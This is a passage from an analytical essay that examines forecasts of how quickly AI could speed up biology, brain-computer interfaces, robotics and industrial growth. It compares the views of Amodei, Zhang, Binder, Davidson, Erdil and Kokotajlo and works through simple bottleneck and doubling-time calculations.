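Once the first part is ten times faster, further improvements to it save at most another six months. Shortening the trials matters much more. AI can also help by choosing better drugs to test, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If the success rate rose from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each would still spend seven years in trials.

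Amodei nevertheless thinks AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines AI that analyses data, plans experiments, directs people or laboratory robots, and invents new methods. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck, and many could have come years earlier. So he guesses that with much more talent, they could come at least ten times as often. He doesn't expect a hundred years of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time however clever the researcher is.

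His argument about talent is plausible, but it relies on looking back at successes. Because we know how useful CRISPR became, it looks like an obvious opportunity that people missed. In the 1980s it was one of many unexplained oddities, and researchers might have had to investigate many others before finding one as valuable. A hundred times as many clever researchers would still need laboratories to test their ideas.

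Amodei also thinks trials can be much shorter. They are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large study. The formula for trial size supports him, since a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. He cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised in nine months, and thinks about a year is possible for very effective drugs. But the vaccine trials could finish quickly because the vaccines worked well and people were catching the virus all the time. Testing whether a drug protects the lungs for a year takes a year, unless researchers can find an early sign that reliably predicts the later result.

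Some readers think he is too optimistic and others think he is too cautious. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that his timetable would require much faster experiments and better data from cells. In a discussion titled *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident that his limits are fixed, given how much more thought AI could devote to getting round them than people ever have. The commenter is right that few of the limits are laws of nature, though finding a way round one may itself take years of experiments. (How far automated research could speed this up is the subject of the next section.)

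Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. If that happened between 2027 and 2029, as he suggested in February 2026, the period would end between 2032 and 2039. On his account, biology would still come last, but before Zhang's deadline of 2044.

Amodei and Zhang may be predicting different events. Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, which would already be better than most biologists, and the following years are for its work to produce results. Zhang does not say whether his biological stage ends when AI can do the research or when patients benefit. In the example above, an AI system that became as good as human drug designers in 2040 would not have an approved drug until the middle of 2047. It would meet a 2044 deadline for being able to do the research but miss the same deadline for benefiting patients by three years.

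### Connecting AI to the brain

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, and software translates them into commands. In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and by September 2025 it had reported twelve users. They can move a cursor and play computer games, and some have controlled a robotic arm. The first user reached about eight bits per second, a measure of how quickly and accurately he could select targets on a screen.

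Other American groups are working on speech. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University decoded 62 words a minute from the brain signals of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. Their system got about one word in four wrong when it used a large vocabulary. A year later a group at the University of California, Davis, got about 97% of words right with another patient, at roughly half that speed. People normally talk at about 160 words a minute.

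In China, researchers at Zhang's university, Tsinghua, developed the NEO implant with the company Neuracle. It rests on the membrane around the brain instead of entering the tissue, which makes surgery safer but the signals less detailed. Its first user received it in October 2023 and learned to grasp objects with an air-powered glove. In 2025 another Chinese group put finer electrodes into the brain of a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games on a computer. Companies and hospitals in both countries have probably treated more people since, but throughout 2025 patients could get these implants only by joining a trial.

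Better AI would help translate the signals, but it can't recover information that the electrodes didn't pick up. Implants also have to last for years inside the body, and regulators want evidence that patients remain safe. These obstacles resemble those in drug development, so there is little reason to expect a sudden breakthrough like ChatGPT.

Tsinghua AIR records Zhang's hope that biological intelligence will restore lost hearing and sight. As with protein structures, some of the technology for this is much older than language models. Cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals for the hearing nerve, have been available since the 1980s, and surgeons had implanted more than a million by 2022. The hearing they provide is far from perfect, but it lets many deaf people follow a conversation.

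### What would count as passing the test?

Zhang's prediction that people will play the piano with their brain waves shows how hard it would be to write a Turing test for this part of the stage. A piano has 88 keys, so choosing one at random takes about 6.5 bits (2^6.5 is about 90). A pianist who plays ten notes a second could make choices worth up to 65 bits a second, not counting rhythm and loudness. At eight bits per second, a person could choose only slightly more than one note a second.

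But a computer could store the whole piece and let the person control only the speed and loudness, which takes far less information. The performance might sound like a skilled pianist's, and a judge who only listened would not know how much the person had contributed. A fair test would have to use unfamiliar music or improvisation, so that the notes could not be stored in advance. An artificial hand that can recognise a cup and pick it up by itself may likewise look natural because its robotics are good, even if it reads very little from the brain.

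Zhang also expects artificial legs to run faster than natural ones. Such legs would fail an imitation test because they were better, so he would need a test of performance instead. A good way for doctors to judge them as medical devices would be to time people with artificial and natural limbs on the same everyday tasks, count the mistakes, and ask users how tired they were afterwards.

But brain-computer interfaces probably don't belong in a definition of AGI that compares machines with people, because the result would depend partly on the wearer. The AI that translates the brain signals can also be very narrow.

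The case for counting AI for the life sciences as part of AGI is much stronger, because research is work that people do. But most of that work belongs to Zhang's first two stages. Reading papers, finding patterns in DNA and designing molecules are information tasks, while growing cells and caring for patients in a trial are physical ones. An AI system that did both as well as people could already do a biologist's job, though it would have to wait for cells to grow, as a biologist does.

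## Would automated research shorten the physical and biological stages?

Ya-Qin Zhang expects robots to match people in about 2035, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to do all AI research by itself in 2027. Both could be right only if eight years of automated research did little to speed up robotics. That might happen if robotics is held back by something other than research, such as a lack of factories, recordings of touch, or permission to use the robots.

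thezvi separates the time until an AI system has an ability from the time until it has some effect in the physical world. Zhang's physical stage seems to require only the ability. A robot that could do all of a plumber's work in a test house would count towards it, even if no other robot like it existed. Replacing the world's plumbers would also take factories, and automated research may speed those up much less.

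### Can better software make robots capable?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks robots will follow quickly once AI can do people's intellectual work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move.

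He also denies that hardware is holding robots back. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers operated by a cable and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such crude equipment, a good enough AI system should be able to do it too.

This partly answers Brooks, who thinks that robots need far better hands. But an amputee with a hook already knows how heavy a bucket is and how a wet handle slips, while a robot's software has to learn this. Binder's argument also requires AI that can do *every* remote job. The Superhuman AI Researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027 might be expert at training models but know very little about handling objects, so it would first have to develop a more general system or a better robot model.

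In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that once AI research is automated, many of AI's current limitations, including how much data it needs, will "melt away relatively quickly".

Automated research could greatly shorten the physical stage if it found a way to train robots on less data. By Goldberg's estimate of the data gap, 10,000 robots would have to record around the clock for ten years to collect enough. With a method that needed a tenth of the data, the same robots could finish in one year. With one that needed a thousandth, they could finish in less than four days. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, but people can learn a new manual task from a few demonstrations, so it is at least possible for a learner that has handled objects before to need far less data.

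Automated researchers could also write better simulators, where robots could practise thousands of times faster than in a real kitchen. But someone would still have to measure how real cloth stretches and real fingers slip to check whether the simulator was accurate.

Some evidence suggests that general AI models are already getting better at controlling robots. DonanımHaber's *The Economist yazdı*, a Turkish summary of an article in The Economist, reports an estimate by the evaluation company Robocurve that the best language models' ability to do real-world tasks with robots doubles every 54 days. METR's doubling time for Tesla's driving was about 20 months, eleven times as long. The summary doesn't explain how Robocurve measures ability or how much the models can do now, so the 54-day estimate can't be used to predict when robots will reach human level. The summary also notes that doing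 a task once is very different from doing it reliably hundreds of times a day for years.

### Factories that build more robots

Once robots can do factory work, they can build more robots. Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect this to lead to very rapid growth in three stages:

- AI first directs human workers, who become much more productive. Physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
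- Robots then replace the workers. With today's physical technology, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.
- Finally, machines on a very small scale build almost any structure that physics allows.

The first stage needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI was good enough at planning and explaining. How much it would add depends on how much better the best workers are than the average. In a comment on *The industrial explosion*, a reader passes on a criticism that the estimate assumes workers' abilities follow a normal distribution, in which very few people are far above average. If the best workers are many times better than the rest, AI that taught everyone to work like them would add much more. But good workers also rely on strength or years of practice, which instructions can't supply.

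The third stage is much more speculative. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, he and Will MacAskill discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week. *The industrial explosion* also compares machines with living things, and the reader objects to treating biology as an upper bound. The speeds that evolution has reached are possible, but faster ones may be too. Still, nobody has built anything like these machines, so this is a poor basis for a date.

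Binder estimates the second stage from official records. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment each one owns. Binder assumes that robots do all the work, and asks how fast the whole system could grow if it put its output into more machines. In simplified form:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (additional machinery built each year ÷ machinery in place)

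If machines worth $100 can build another $69 worth in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the total doubles in one year, assuming the new machines start work at once (the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69). Binder calculates a doubling time of roughly one year for the United States, or well under two including the time it takes to build factories. Robots and chips are such a small share of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the result.

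Today's economy grows far more slowly because a new factory is useless without human workers. Investors would have a strong reason to pay for robots that removed this limit. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. He leaves out repairs, electricity and computing, but even if these costs quadrupled the payback time, it would still be less than six months.

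But the growth would start slowly. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, economic output would take several years to double, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Companies would compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive.

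| Source | Situation | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | First years after AGI | Several years to double |
| Hadshar and Davidson | AI directs human workers | Tenfold within a few years |
| Binder | Fully automated industry | Doubles about every year |
| Hadshar and Davidson | Robot factories | Copy themselves about once a year |
| Davidson and MacAskill | Later stages | Perhaps doubles every week |

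Binder agrees with Hadshar and Davidson about robot factories but expects slower growth in the years before them. A tenfold increase within five years would mean doubling every 18 months, while Binder expects one doubling to take several years. He assumes existing production methods, so he may underestimate what well-directed workers could do. But his estimate also accounts for the shortage of equipment, which good instructions can't fix quickly.

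### Steps that AI can't hurry

Suppose that a working robot economy is 15 years away at today's pace, and that the steps towards it happen one after another. Steps that account for 70% of the time consist mostly of thinking, such as designing robots and writing their software. The other 30% are things like building power stations, wearing out test hands and waiting for permits. If AI makes the first group ten times faster and the second no faster, then

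overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.7/10 + 0.3) = 1 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 2.7

The 15 years become about five and a half, of which the slow steps take four and a half. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, the total would fall by only one more year, so the estimate depends much more on the size of the slow share than on how fast AI thinks. If the slow share were 10% instead of 30%, the speed-up would be 5.3 times and the robot economy would be less than three years away.

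Binder makes a similar calculation but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. If people still have to do one task in 20, he says, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. This works for tasks that people can do side by side. Twenty inspectors can check twenty factories at once, but they can't make concrete set in a twentieth of the time. The twentyfold figure also assumes that people have to do only 5% of the tasks. If they had to do 30%, production could grow only about threefold.

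Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at how fast factories expanded in past emergencies, such as American mobilisation in the Second World War and Ukraine's production of drones. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. That is much less than tenfold, but people ran those factories, and Epoch AI assumes that people will also run the factories that make robots. The figures therefore describe how fast industry can grow without the help that Binder and Davidson have in mind.

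Rapid growth is still possible. Epoch AI estimates that companies made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, production would reach 10 million a year in about 2030, after a little over nine doublings. Epoch AI warns that the rate comes from a tiny starting number, and considers four-legged robots a more reliable guide. Their production doubles every ten months. If humanoid production grew at that slower rate, it would reach 10 million a year in about 2033. Production of factory arms, a mature product, doubles only every eight years.

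Prices have fallen as production has grown. DonanımHaber reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan. But these figures don't measure whether the robots can do useful work, and companies won't buy 10 million humanoids a year unless the robots can.

Laws could also slow the adoption of robots. Binder accepts this but thinks a permanent ban would fail, because any country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than its neighbours. If its industry doubled every year, a two-year lead would give it four times their output. This argument is stronger for factories than for care homes, because a manufacturer can move its robots to a country with looser rules, but a robot that washes elderly patients in Germany has to be legal there.

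Demand seems less likely to be a limit at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But if output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in less than four years. Growth after that would depend on people wanting new things, or on countries and companies continuing to build machines to keep up with one another, as Binder expects.

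### The debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much slower progress than Kokotajlo does. The two compared forecasts with Ajeya Cotra in November 2023. Erdil recalls in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that he expected to wait about three times as long as Cotra, who expected to wait about three times as long as Kokotajlo.

Erdil's own date has since moved earlier. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, or about 2045. In the November 2026 debate, his median for full automation was 2040. Patel's summary doesn't define full automation, but if it includes manual jobs, Erdil now expects a harder milestone about five years before the date he gave for remote work.

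The two men mainly disagreed about what Erdil called a software-only singularity. In this scenario, computing power and the supply of data not generated by AI stay fixed. Better AI uses both more efficiently to do AI research, which produces even better AI, and the cycle continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil said it might produce ten years of progress in six months.

The cycle speeds up only if discoveries don't become too hard to find. If each doubling of total research effort makes AI more than twice as efficient, every round takes less time than the one before. Below that threshold, rounds take longer and progress gradually stalls. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the evidence on both sides. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting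 harder to find, which supports Erdil. Patel thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to mathematics, where AI went from mistakes in arithmetic to a claimed Millennium Prize solution in about three years. But a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing an idea in AI research often requires training a model, and a fixed supply of chips limits how many models a company can train.

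Patel reports that Erdil saw about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than a 50% chance, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo himself called it "slightly more likely than not" that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and said this might not happen until 2028 or 2029.

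These probabilities are close enough that events may not settle the argument. If there is no explosion before 2029, someone who trusts both men equally now should consider Erdil's view about 1.6 times as likely as Kokotajlo's (80% divided by 50%). If there is one, they should consider Kokotajlo's view 2.5 times as likely as Erdil's (50% divided by 20%).

Kokotajlo would probably reject the bottleneck calculation's assumption that 30% of the work can't be sped up. If AI became far better than any human engineer, it might find robot designs that need fewer tests, or ways to build with parts that factories already make. Erdil would more likely reject the assumption that thinking will soon become ten times faster, because he doubts that AI can speed up research that much without more computing power and data.

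Erdil does expect physical change, though. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Metacast's account of an interview with them that year, reports that they considered an intelligence explosion implausible but expected the economy to double every year or two. They thought AI would transform the economy through more hardware and many complementary inventions, not through research software alone. On this view, the digital and physical stages advance together because each depends on the other.

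Other forecasters expect much less growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* discusses a forecast of 10% growth a year by 2035, which would double the economy in about seven years. One speaker jokes that economists will call this insanely high and AI people will call it insanely low.

Erdil also expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. If that happens, robots will have improved faster than many people expected, though mistakes matter less in folding than in many other manual tasks. We would still learn little about who is right, because Kokotajlo presumably expects it too.

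### Is Erdil's 2040 the same as Zhang's?

Erdil's median of 2040 is close to Zhang's forecast of AGI between 2040 and 2045, but they predict different milestones. Erdil's is full automation, which on a plain reading leaves no job for people to do, while Zhang's definition of AGI allows AI to fail at one task in twenty. Erdil's milestone does not, however, require brain-computer interfaces, which are part of Zhang's biological stage.

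Their expectations for the next few years also differ. Erdil gives up to a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert by about 2029. Zhang expects AI only to match people at language, images and sound by then. He gives no probabilities, and his timetable doesn't suggest that the later stages might arrive ten years early. Erdil's 2040 is the middle of a very wide range, so its agreement with Zhang's date is mostly a coincidence.

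### Would the stages run together?

If automated research sped up all of Zhang's stages equally, the gaps between them would shrink. Suppose it begins in January 2028 and Zhang's 2025 dates are right without it. The physical stage would then have 7 years left and the biological stage 12 to 17. The table shows what happens if both go 2.7 times as fast, and if biology goes only 1.6 times as fast, as in the earlier example of a drug that still needs seven years of trials and approval.

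| Assumption | Physical stage ends | Biological stage ends | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's dates | About 2035 | 2040 to 2045 | 5 to 10 years |
| Both 2.7 times faster | 2030 | 2032 to 2034 | 2 to 4 years |
| Physical 2.7 times, biological 1.6 times | 2030 | 2035 to 2038 | 5 to 8 years |

In the last row, both stages finish years earlier, but they don't move much closer together, because the physical stage gains more from automated research. Automated research could therefore make Zhang's dates too late without changing the order of his stages. The dates in the table are only illustrative, because Zhang may already have allowed for some help from AI, and nobody has measured what share of the work in either stage could go faster.

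Companies' choices also affect the order of the stages. Kokotajlo said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to automate AI research first so they can go faster. If they devote most of their computing power to that, robotics and biology may get less attention for a year or two and then a lot at once.

Progress in the later stages could also speed up the earlier ones. Robots that build chip factories would increase the supply of computing power, which Erdil's software-only scenario treats as fixed. Robots could also run laboratories day and night, so biologists could test many more ideas at once. That would help early experiments more than clinical trials.
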